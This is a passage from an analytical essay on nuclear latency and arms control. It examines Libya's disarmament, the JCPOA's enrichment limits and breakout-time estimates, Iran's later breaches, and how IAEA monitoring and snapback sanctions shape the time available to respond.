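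Libya retained almost no capacity, but it had little to begin with. According to *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* (Hart and Kile 2005), Libya bought heavily from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan but could not use most of what it bought. It had 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. Libyan scientists began three cascades and completed only the smallest, which had nine machines. Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better model but received only two, and many parts, mostly casings. After its first inspections, the IAEA judged the weapons programme to be in its very early stages.

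In January 2004, American officials flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment from Libya's nuclear and missile programmes. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014), a team that returned in March prepared another 1,000 tons for shipment, enough to fill 55 trailer trucks. Russia took back 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it had supplied for Libya's research reactor.

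The United States made its concessions in stages as the equipment left. It lifted its travel restrictions in February, allowed most trade in April, restored diplomatic ties in June and ended most of the remaining sanctions in September, when it also released Libyan assets that the Carnegie Endowment puts at $1 billion. Libya stayed on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, which still barred arms exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*, although the Carnegie Endowment describes the September step as the end of all remaining sanctions. The Security Council had lifted the UN sanctions separately, three months before Libya's announcement, after Libya accepted responsibility for the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing.

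It is hard to say how much the prospect of sanctions relief influenced Libya's decision. Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq and the October 2003 interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Others pointed to the damage from sanctions and to Libya's years of efforts to end its isolation. If fear of invasion was the main reason, the sanctions relief Libya accepted is a poor guide to what a less frightened government would accept.

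Within a year, Muammar Gaddafi was complaining that Libya had received neither proper compensation nor security guarantees. Hart and Kile report that he said this in a November 2004 interview, adding that other countries would not follow Libya's example unless it was compensated. He could not act on the complaint, because the centrifuges were in Tennessee and his main supplier's network had been exposed. When NATO intervened against him in 2011, he had no nuclear programme to use as a threat. But a nine-machine cascade would not have saved him, so his fall is weaker evidence for keeping nuclear plants than many governments may take it to be.

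### Iran's interim agreement

Iran had far more to bargain with. In November 2013 it had about 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m model, as well as seven tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas and nearly 200 kilograms of gas enriched to almost 20 percent. That month Iran agreed to the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), a renewable six-month deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised to stop enriching above 5 percent and to dilute its 20 percent gas or convert it to oxide for research reactor fuel. It also promised not to install more centrifuges, run its idle ones or start up the Arak reactor.

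Under the interim deal, each side gave up little that it could not quickly take back. Iran did not have to remove any centrifuges. The Arms Control Association found that four cascades with 696 machines ran throughout the deal at Fordow, Iran's plant inside a mountain, but enriched only to 3.5 percent. The other governments kept the main sanctions in place but let Iran continue selling oil at the existing, much reduced level. RFE/RL reported that the relief was worth $6 billion to $7 billion, including easier access to $4.2 billion. In a fact sheet archived by The American Presidency Project, the White House said that the deal was not "an acceptable end state".

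The larger concession was in the terms for the final agreement. The six governments accepted in advance that it would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme", although the Security Council had been ordering Iran to suspend enrichment since 2006. They also agreed to treat Iran like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons once the final agreement expired. The two sides still had to negotiate how much enrichment Iran could keep and how long the limits would last.

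The interim deal itself added only a little to Iran's breakout time. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the 2015 agreement, puts that time at one to two months before the interim deal and two to three months in 2015. The Arms Control Association gives two to three months for the earlier date as well. But the deal stopped breakout time from shrinking during the negotiations, and it removed the uranium gas enriched to 20 percent that made a fast breakout easiest.

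### The limits of 2015

The JCPOA's main limits are in *Annex I*, published by the European External Action Service. They took effect on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day, and most had an end date.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at Natanz | 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent | 15 years |
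| Fordow | No uranium; at most 1,044 IR-1s, idle or making isotopes for medicine and industry | 15 years |
| Research with uranium | Small tests of four advanced models, with no enriched product kept | 10 years |
| Reprocessing and work on uranium or plutonium metal | None, with narrow exceptions | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | New core with low plutonium output; all used fuel leaves Iran | Lifetime of the reactor |

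The research limits were detailed because better centrifuges would eventually undo the cap on their number. The limits slowed Iran's engineers but still let them learn. For most of the first decade, Iran could test the IR-4 only singly and in a group of up to ten, and the IR-5 only as a single machine. It could test its most advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, in small groups, growing to 30 machines of each after eight and a half years. Iran had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium from the tests back together so that no stock of enriched uranium built up. It could design new models on computers, but needed approval from the agreement's joint commission before building a prototype.

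The change to the Arak reactor was the part of the deal that Iran could least easily reverse. The original reactor would have produced plutonium well suited to weapons. Iran agreed to remove the reactor vessel, fill its openings with concrete and rebuild the reactor with foreign help to a new design limited to 20 megawatts. The Arms Control Association estimated that the new design would produce less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, far short of a significant quantity. The deal also banned several kinds of computer modelling and equipment relevant to explosives, with no expiry date.

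Iran stored its surplus centrifuges, along with their pipes and electrical equipment, in a hall at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. It could use the stored IR-1s to replace broken machines, and it would need some of the advanced ones for its later expansion. Iran also sold or diluted most of its enriched uranium, about 12 tonnes in various forms, and received natural uranium in return for what it sold. A state can restart a stored centrifuge much faster than it can enrich several tonnes of uranium again, so exporting the stock was the more lasting concession.

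Iran had to take the main nuclear steps before it received most of the benefits. On Implementation Day the Security Council's earlier sanctions ended, and the European Union and the United States lifted the nuclear-related sanctions that had cut Iran's oil exports and excluded its banks from international payments. Iran also regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad. Most American companies still couldn't trade with Iran, because Washington kept older sanctions over terrorism and human rights. If Iran seriously broke its promises, any of the other participating states could restore the UN sanctions through a procedure that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

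### From two or three months to a year

American negotiators had instructions to raise Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, an interview with a former National Nuclear Security Administration official. The official compared the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stock and its enrichment level to sliders. Negotiators could let one rise if they lowered another enough to keep the same breakout time.

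Heinonen's estimates for Iran before the deal show why negotiators reduced both the number of centrifuges and the stockpile of enriched uranium. The bottom row of this table scales his estimates to 5,060 centrifuges.

| Centrifuges | With Iran's old stock of low-enriched uranium | Starting from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| About 9,000 | 3 months | 6 to 7 months |
| 5,060 | Just over 5 months | About 12 months |

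Neither limit would have been enough alone. The 300 kilograms of gas that Iran kept contained about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so a breakout would have had to rely mostly on natural uranium. This stock would have shortened the breakout time a little, but the inefficiency of Iran's cascades would have lengthened it.

The official comparison of breakout times also depended on how idle centrifuges were counted. *Uranium* explains that the earlier figure of two to three months assumed Iran would use every installed centrifuge, including thousands that had never enriched anything. The later figure of twelve months left out the stored IR-2ms, so the size of the increase depended partly on a judgment about how quickly Iran could reinstall them.

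### Selling time

Under the JCPOA, Iran kept its ability to enrich uranium on a large scale but gave up the use of most of it for ten years. It also accepted tight limits on its uranium stock for fifteen years, and would then be free to build as many centrifuges as it liked. In return, the other governments got a period in which any breakout at a declared plant would be slow. Without a deal, according to *Uranium*, Iran could have added machines and stock until its breakout time was a few weeks or days. The chapter concludes that the JCPOA "postpones that day".

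The deal's value to the other governments depends partly on what they could do with the time they gained. They might hope for a less hostile government in Tehran, a follow-on agreement, or an Iranian decision that enrichment was a waste of money. If none of these happened, they would face the same negotiation again, with an Iran that had better centrifuges. Iran received its money held abroad near the start. But it benefited from access to oil markets and foreign banks year by year, and other governments could withdraw that access, so they had not given Iran all the deal's benefits in advance.

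Iran's expansion was to begin before the last limits expired. The agreement's text, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, provided for "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace". The details were in a separate enrichment plan, which Iran gave to the IAEA and the parties did not publish. The Associated Press obtained the plan in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) then reproduced its sections and used them to estimate breakout time at the end of year 13, in January 2029.

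During years 11 to 13, Iran planned to replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges, depending on how well they worked, to produce a total of about 12,500 SWU a year. It would also add one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s, which the institute expected to produce 975 and 1,092 SWU a year, respectively. The combined output would be 14,567 SWU a year, about three times that of the 5,060 IR-1s. Dividing the original twelve-month breakout time by three gives four months. A year earlier, with less detail about the plan, the institute had estimated six months.

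The institute called the estimate preliminary and acknowledged that simple scaling might make breakout time look too short, partly because tripling a plant's output does not make preparation three times faster. Some of the machines might also have underperformed. The IR-8 had not yet enriched any uranium, and the IR-4 had a part that tended to crack. But the estimate does not depend much on the newest models. If the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades had both failed, the same method would still give between four and five months. Breakout time could also have been shorter than estimated, because the plan set a minimum of 2,500 machines however powerful each one became. If Iran had raised their output to 6 SWU each, those machines alone would have produced 15,000 SWU a year.

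In defense of the agreement, the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, which explains breakout calculations, said that limits on advanced centrifuges would keep Iran's total enrichment capacity constant in years 11 to 13. The plan's wording contradicts this, since it describes a "roughly linear" expansion in those years from the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s. A stronger defense is that the caps on stockpile size and enrichment level would have lasted until year 15, and monitoring of uranium ore and centrifuge parts would have lasted longer. Even four months was more than Iran's breakout time before the deal. A breakout at declared plants would also have remained easy to detect, and therefore unattractive.

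That reply works better for an open violation than for a hidden one. If inspectors took three months to confirm a concealed violation, as Heinonen thought they might, a breakout time of four months would leave only one month to respond. Breakout time would probably have shrunk further after year 13. The institute reports that Iran hoped to build quickly towards 100,000 SWU a year. At that capacity, the same simple scaling gives a breakout time of about two and a half weeks. In *Uranium*, some contributors expected a breakout time of two to three months at year 15, while others expected a few weeks.

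### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

The agreement broke down before its main limits expired. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, citing the expiry dates among his objections, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to those limits. The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, in August and November. The sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, so most large European firms left. Iran lost much of the benefit of the deal even though the other parties had stayed in it.

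Iran kept to the limits for a year after the United States left the deal. In January 2019, the Arms Control Association notes, the American director of national intelligence still put Iran's breakout time at about a year. The United States was then getting Iran's restraint without giving anything in return. Iran's leaders waited partly because European governments were promising to protect trade, and a quick breach might have united those governments with Washington. But because Iran waited, the United States had little to lose at first by leaving.

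In May 2019 Iran began to break the limits one at a time, usually giving the Europeans a deadline to provide economic relief before it took the next step. These announced, reversible steps were the kind of small, believable threats that Volpe's theory describes.

| Date | Iran's step | What other governments did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds 300 kg, then enriches above 3.67 percent | Europeans open a small trade channel; France proposes a $15 billion credit line, which Washington does not support |
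| September to November 2019 | Drops research limits, resumes enrichment at Fordow | United States adds sanctions |
| January 2020 | Announces that no operational limits remain | Britain, France and Germany begin the formal dispute process |
| January to February 2021 | Enriches to 20 percent, ends the extra inspections of 2015 | New American administration offers talks |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent | Indirect talks with the United States begin in Vienna |

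The early steps left Iran far short of its position before the deal. By June 2020 it was running more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines, and outside estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months. Iran still allowed the inspections, so other governments could see how far it had gone and what it would have to undo. The steps of 2021 were more serious because Iran enriched to 60 percent for the first time, which gave its engineers experience they would keep.

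Iran also had motives other than bargaining for those later steps. Its parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent in December 2020, days after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, and the government announced 60 percent enrichment two days after sabotage at Natanz. A government under that kind of attack may want to show that it can't be stopped, whether or not anyone offers it money.

By the end of 2021, Iran had gained very little from its breaches. The European trade channel had handled almost no business, the French credit line had not materialized, and Iran's sharpest escalation had been followed by talks but not by restored American sanctions relief. Even the talks are hard to credit to the breaches, because Joe Biden had promised during his campaign to rejoin the deal if Iran complied with it. At most, a shorter breakout time made the subject more urgent for an administration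 that already wanted to negotiate. The breaches also gave the two sides more to argue about, because they now had to decide how to deal with Iran's new centrifuges and the knowledge it had gained from them.

### Whether the retained capacity was worth conceding

The best argument for letting Iran keep some enrichment is that it would probably not have signed otherwise. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,500 while the Security Council was ordering it to stop enriching. Of the states discussed here, only Iran and North Korea had a working route to fissile material, and neither agreed at the start to dismantle it. Libya, which had no such route, did agree to dismantle its programme. Two cases can't establish a rule, and harsher sanctions might eventually have brought Iran to accept less, but its programme would have grown in the meantime.

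This argument supports some enrichment, but not by itself the schedule for years 11 to 13, under which Iran's output would have tripled. The Institute for Science and International Security thought the expanded programme would almost certainly never make economic sense, and wanted other governments to press Iran to abandon most of it. Negotiators could in principle have accepted 5,060 centrifuges and held out for a longer period, or for slower growth afterwards. It is not known what Iran would have demanded in return for the extra years.

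Retained capacity is also supposed to protect the state that keeps it by giving the other side a reason to honor the deal, but it will not do so if the other government does not much value the deal. The American government knew that North Korea in 2002 and Iran in 2018 could restart their plants. It still stopped providing the benefits it had promised, because the officials in charge thought the deal was a bad one or expected pressure to produce a better one. The capacity did let North Korea and Iran retaliate afterwards, which Libya could not have done.

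Critics' claim that the JCPOA legitimized the threat is strongest on legal grounds. The agreement ended the Security Council's order to suspend enrichment and promised Iran normal treatment once the limits expired, so the acceptance of enrichment was meant to outlast the limits. *Uranium*, which is otherwise fairly favourable to the deal, counts it as a drawback that Iran would keep a substantial enrichment industry and the technical capacity to expand it after 15 years. But Iran had defied the Council's order for years, and it observed the agreement's limits until a year after the American withdrawal.

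It is less clear that the deal taught other states to build enrichment plants as a way to win concessions. Iran had endured years of sanctions before it had any capacity to bargain with, lost much of the sanctions relief within three years, and gained almost nothing by threatening to expand again. The Institute for Science and International Security predicted in 2016 that Iran's planned expansion would raise the risk of war, perhaps from year 9 of the deal and certainly by year 13. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, in what would have been year 10. By then, though, Iran had gone far beyond the plan and the United States had been out of the agreement for seven years, so the attack is weak evidence about whether the original schedule would have led to war.

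## Whether retained capacity can be limited and monitored

A limit on enrichment helps the other side only if that side can detect a breach, decide on a response and carry it out in less than the breakout time. The part of breakout time that remains after detection is the response window.

### Detection goals and breakout time

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. The goals depend on how close the material is to use in a weapon. The table shows the result of subtracting each goal from two illustrative breakout times.

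| Material diverted | Detection goal | Left of a one-year breakout | Left of a two-week breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium | 1 month | 11 months | Nothing (detection about 2 weeks too late) |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 3 months | 9 months | Nothing (about 11 weeks too late) |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 1 year | Nothing | Nothing (about 50 weeks too late) |

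The JCPOA's one-year breakout time assumed a start from low-enriched and natural uranium, for which the detection goal was also one year. Inspectors could have met that goal and still reported a breach only on the day the material was ready. Inspectors often work faster than the goal requires, but the negotiators wanted more certainty, so the JCPOA let inspectors visit Natanz daily and install instruments that ran between visits.

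The IAEA based its goals on conversion times, its estimates of how long a state would take to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. These range from 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium already in metal form to 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The glossary's 2022 edition keeps the conversion times but redefines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a state's path to weapons material. The IAEA uses detection time to plan how often to inspect. The new definition is better for a state with advanced centrifuges because inspections can become more frequent as the state's breakout time shrinks.

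Detection is also a matter of probability. For checks on nuclear accounts, the 2001 glossary gives a "high" detection probability of 90 percent and a "low" one of 20 percent, with a false alarm rate that is usually 5 percent or less. If inspectors made independent monthly checks at the low probability, they would need eleven months to reach a 90 percent chance of catching a continuing diversion. Over a year of such checks, at a 5 percent false alarm rate, a state that had diverted nothing would have a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm. Governments therefore need some of the response window to find out whether an alarm is real.

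Continuous monitoring could reveal a breach at a declared plant within a day. If breakout takes two weeks, that leaves 13 days to respond. This might be enough time for a government that has already planned an air strike, but not for sanctions or negotiation, so a short breakout time favours military force.

### What inspectors can verify

Declared stocks are the easiest thing to verify. Enrichment plants keep uranium gas in steel cylinders, which inspectors can weigh, sample and seal. A seal shows whether someone has opened a cylinder, though it does not prevent them from doing so, and electronic seals also record when it was opened. Cameras cover the periods between visits. Together, seals and cameras provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that saves inspectors from remeasuring everything at each visit. The IAEA checked about 27,900 seals in 2021 and had more than 1,300 facilities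 and other locations under safeguards.

Inspectors can also measure the enrichment level well. Traditionally they took gas samples and waited weeks for laboratory results, but an online enrichment monitor takes the measurement at the plant. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a known energy, so a detector on a pipe can measure how much uranium-235 is inside. Pressure and temperature sensors show how much gas the pipe holds in total, and comparing the two amounts gives the enrichment level. The JCPOA allowed the IAEA to use these monitors for 15 years, so inspectors could have learned quickly that Natanz was enriching above 3.67 percent.

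Inspectors who can enter the halls can easily count the installed centrifuges, and they can compare the building with the design the state has declared. Output is harder to establish because engineers may get more out of the same machine. According to *Uranium*, the JCPOA required Iran and the IAEA to agree on how to measure performance, so that a significant improvement in the IR-1 would exceed the cap even if the number of machines did not change.

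Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, so they are weak at centrifuge factories, where the new machines contain none. The JCPOA filled this gap for a time. It suspended production of IR-1 centrifuges for ten years unless Iran's stock of spares fell below 500. From the end of year 8, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but until after year 10 it had to build them without rotors, the tubes that spin inside them. Inspectors were to monitor Iran's stock of rotor tubes and bellows, another essential part, for 20 years. This monitoring depends heavily on continuity, because inspectors who lose track of production for a few years can later count the machines they find but can't be sure how many Iran made.

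Undeclared sites are even harder to monitor. In 1997, after discovering undeclared nuclear work in several countries, the IAEA adopted the model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state must then declare more, including uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and allow "complementary access", which means visits outside the normal inspection routine, usually at 24 hours' notice. These visits are fairly rare. Hiroshima for Peace, a website on disarmament, reports that the IAEA made 140 of them between July 2021 and June 2022, compared with 2,262 ordinary inspections and 676 checks of plant designs.

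The JCPOA also set a deadline for resolving disputes over suspicious sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access, the joint commission then had seven days to settle the matter by majority vote, and Iran had three days to comply. Critics thought the total of 24 days was too long. That is only about 7 percent of a one-year breakout time, and traces of uranium usually last much longer than 24 days. But with a two-week breakout time, the state could have enough material for a weapon before inspectors entered the site.

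Even with the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can't prove that a state has no hidden plant. It can reach a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use if it reviews all the information it has and finds no sign of anything else. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency reached this conclusion in 2024 for 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still looking for undeclared activity. Most of these states were under no particular suspicion, but negotiators of an agreement with a former hedger can't assume that inspectors will soon be able to reach the broader conclusion.

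Inspectors have no way to measure or remove know-how. An agreement can slow engineers' learning, as the JCPOA's research limits did, but cannot make them forget what they already know. *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) estimates that Iran's best centrifuges in June 2025 were roughly six times as efficient as those it had in 2015. It argues that the skills behind them "cannot be bombed away".

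### How quickly limits reverse

Two agreements can allow the same number of working centrifuges and give very different protection, depending on what happens to the other centrifuges. The table ranks common limits roughly by how quickly they can be reversed, starting with the quickest. The times are judgments, except for the figures on exported stocks.

| Limit | What the state must do to reverse it | Rough time |
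|---|---|---|
| Unplugging machines | Switch them on | Days to weeks |
| Storing machines under seal | Reinstall them | Months |
| Removing machines from the country | Make or buy new ones | Months to years |
| Exporting enriched stocks | Enrich the uranium again | 11 months a tonne at 5,000 SWU a year, 2 months at 30,000 |
| Destroying machines, halls and factories | Rebuild all of them | Many months to many years |

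The figures for exported stocks assume that making a kilogram of 3.67 percent uranium from natural uranium takes 4.7 SWU, an estimate from *Coming Up Short*, a Strategic Simplicity blog post on breakout times. Where exports rank depends on what else the state keeps. A state with 5,000 IR-1s would need almost a year to replace a tonne of exported low-enriched uranium, but a state with much better machines could do it in a few months. A state that keeps 60 percent uranium may have a short breakout time even after most of its centrifuges are destroyed.

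Storing centrifuges under seal makes a breach easier to detect early, an advantage the times in the table don't reflect. A broken seal is unmistakable, so the response window can open before the first machine is back in place. If the machines are unplugged but left in their halls, inspectors might not learn of a breach until enrichment has begun. A state that exports its stocks no longer has to monitor them, but someone must still check that it isn't making more.

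Destroying nuclear facilities is a less lasting limit when engineers know how to rebuild them. Stanford CDDRL's *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* argues that the attacks of 2025 and 2026 set Iran back only temporarily because it can rebuild its facilities quickly. That argument concerns Iran's ability to rebuild, and in October 2026 the IAEA's director general said his agency had seen no actual effort since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

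### Why storage buys less time than it did

*Coming Up Short* uses a deliberately simple model to compare the JCPOA with possible new limits on Iran. In the model, a state needs a tonne of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, which it enriches further to weapons grade. It installs more centrifuges every month while its existing ones do this work. The model's estimate for 2015 assumes 340 extra IR-1 centrifuges a month, each producing about 1 SWU a year. The newer estimates assume Iran's 2025 installation rate of about 1,020 machines a month, each producing about 6 SWU a year.

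| Starting point | Capacity added each month | Time to make the tonne | Total breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCPOA limits in 2015 | 340 SWU a year | 7 months | About a year |
| JCPOA limits with newer machines | 6,120 SWU a year | Just over 3 months | 4 to 5 months |
| No centrifuges or enriched uranium at first | 6,120 SWU a year | About 5 months | 6 to 7 months |

The total for 2015 includes an allowance for preparing the plant, which Strategic Simplicity admits involved "some hand-waving", but the comparison matters more than the exact times. In 2015, a month of installation would have added about 7 percent to the capacity of the 5,000 machines Iran was allowed to run. A month of installing the newer machines would more than double that capacity. How fast a state can install machines is therefore much more important than it was, and the machines an agreement leaves running matter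 much less.

On these figures, even an agreement that left Iran with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium would give a shorter breakout time than the JCPOA did. It would add only about two months to the breakout time that the JCPOA's limits would provide today. *Coming Up Short* compares Iran to a runner who is now so fast that moving the starting line back cannot make up the difference.

The model assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges to keep installing them at this rate. In 2025 it may have been installing machines made earlier, and the attacks damaged its factories. If Iran could install only a third as many advanced machines each month, it would need about eight months to make the tonne from nothing, instead of five, by the same arithmetic. That three-month delay is longer than the delay from giving up the 5,000 IR-1s and 300 kilograms of uranium that the JCPOA let Iran keep. This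 is a strong argument for negotiating over stored centrifuges, the parts to make more, and the factories.

The Washington Institute proposes banning advanced centrifuges and setting limits that last at least 50 years. The ban would help if inspectors could find the existing machines and watch the factories, because a state forced back to IR-1s would need far more machines to do the same work. The case for 50-year limits is weaker. They would avoid the early expansion the JCPOA allowed, but successive governments would have to keep providing benefits for 50 years, and the United States withdrew from the JCPOA after less than three.

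### Inspection as a security risk

Many states refuse monitoring even when they intend to comply and monitoring could make their restraint believable. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to show that a state isn't arming may also show how to attack it, or reveal that it is weaker than it seems. The state then has a reason to refuse inspection even if it has nothing forbidden to hide.

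In their model, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. If later payoffs count as much as present ones, the first state keeps the deal when:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. G is what the first state gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward the first state expects to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is its temptation to cheat.

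With invented values of 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, deterring a secret effort with a 10 percent chance of success requires at least a 44 percent chance of detection. If better technology raises the chance of success to 15 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 76 percent. Inspections must also be safe for the state that accepts them. If any inspection with more than a 60 percent chance of detection would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the deal, an agreement would be possible in the first case but not in the second.

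The model helps explain why nuclear agreements concentrate on fissile material. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are usually large, few and slow to produce it. To verify a ban on weaponization, inspectors might need to enter many military bases, where they would also see much that is useful to an enemy. Coe and Vaynman say that the JCPOA provided close monitoring of civilian plants but none of military facilities. This was true of routine monitoring, but the agreement's procedure for suspicious sites did not exempt military ones.

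Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Much of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, but recordings of his meetings show him and his advisers worrying that inspections would endanger the regime.

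Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and avoided the 2003 war. That is harder to believe, because Iraq did readmit inspectors in November 2002 and let them into presidential sites. They found no active weapons programme, and the United States still invaded in March 2003. More transparency might have made war harder to justify, but the government asking for inspections must also be willing to accept reassuring findings.

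Evidence from other arms control efforts is more favourable to the theory. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but could not agree on land and air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

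An online enrichment monitor similarly reports the enrichment level and little else of military use. Using an international agency can also reduce the trade-off if its staff disclose only whether the state is complying. Iraq's experience shows why a government may not trust that arrangement.

These cases show that the trade-off has blocked some agreements, but not how often. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending. According to an article in War on the Rocks, governments have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, but they must still balance transparency against secrecy.

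Iran is a current test of monitoring. In November 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused the IAEA access to the bombed plants until the war had permanently ended. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he also suggested the agency's request was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also cited security concerns and an American offer of a reward for nuclear information.

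The theory would predict this refusal from a state at war, since a damage survey could help an enemy plan its next strike. But a state hiding uranium would give the same reasons, so the refusal is weak evidence for either explanation. The attacks also don't prove that inspections exposed Iran's plants. Foreign governments had known about Natanz since 2002 and had publicly revealed Fordow in 2009, before inspectors first visited it. Inspections may have added useful detail, but ending them could not make the sites secret again.

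### Whether a breach brings a response

The JCPOA's negotiators expected that Russia or China might veto new UN sanctions even if inspectors found a clear breach, so they designed a "snapback" that reversed the effect of the veto. A participant with a serious complaint would first take it to the joint commission, which had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers could have another 15 days, and an advisory board could give an opinion, which the commission then had five days to consider. If the dispute remained, the participant could notify the Security Council.

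The earlier sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain or France, for example, could bring back the sanctions on its own.

The full snapback procedure could take 65 days. If inspectors noticed an open breach within two weeks, sanctions would return about 11 weeks after the breach, leaving roughly nine months of a one-year breakout. If they needed three months to confirm a hidden breach, about seven months would remain. With a two-week breakout, Iran would have enough material for a weapon before the joint commission reached its first deadline. Snapback could still deter Iran beforehand or punish it afterward, but it could not interrupt a breakout that short.

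Snapback's severity was also a weakness. It restored all the earlier UN sanctions at once, and Iran had stated in the agreement that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. Snapback was therefore a poor response to a small excess of uranium, because it was likely to end the limits it was meant to protect. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute process in January 2020 but did not notify the Security Council until August 2025. The power to restore the sanctions was due to lapse that October, although the caps on enrichment level and uranium stocks were meant to last another five years.

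Snapback also relied on Iran having something to lose. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, even perfect detection deters little if the reward for compliance is small. After the United States reimposed its own sanctions in 2018, Iran was getting much less from the deal, so the threat to take away the rest deterred it less, and better monitoring could not have made up for that.

### Shared ownership of enrichment

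Multinational enrichment would change who controls the capacity, not just limit its size. Several governments would own a plant together, share its fuel and place their own staff inside it. A country that wanted to use the plant for weapons would first have to expel its partners, which would alert them at once and add the seizure of their property to any dispute with inspectors. Urenco, owned by British, Dutch and German interests, shows that governments can run such a business for decades, though its founding countries were already close partners.

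*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the problem that such proposals address, which is that governments want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A shared plant could meet a real need for reactor fuel, but a plant large enough to be commercially viable would fail the breakout test by a wide margin. A plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year, enough for eight to ten large reactors, could perform the 5,000 SWU needed for a weapon from natural uranium in under two days, not counting preparation. Its safety would therefore depend on its location and on who could operate it.

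If the plant stood in Iran, the other owners could supply the centrifuges as sealed units and withhold the designs and spare parts. Urenco's technology already works in the United States and France under arrangements that restrict the hosts' access to it. This would limit what Iranian engineers learned, but Iran could still expel its partners and keep the plant. Because Iran already knows how to make centrifuges, the arrangement would also do little about undeclared sites unless inspectors could look for them. Shared programmes can also spread knowledge, as when A. Q. Khan acquired centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco.

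Putting the plant in another country would be safer for everyone else, but Iran would have to trust its partners to deliver the fuel. It has reason to doubt them, because it invested in the 1970s in Eurodif, a multinational enrichment company with a plant in France, and never received enriched uranium from the company after the 1979 revolution. A plant abroad would also leave Iran unable to restart enrichment if the others stopped keeping their side of the agreement.

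## Iran's capacity after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Iran is the hardest current test of whether latent nuclear capability is a bargaining asset. By June 2025, its breakout time was probably less than a week. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants that month and went to war with it again in February 2026. The IAEA has not been able to establish what capability survived, but the United States still wants Iran to give up whatever remains.

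### The stock at its peak

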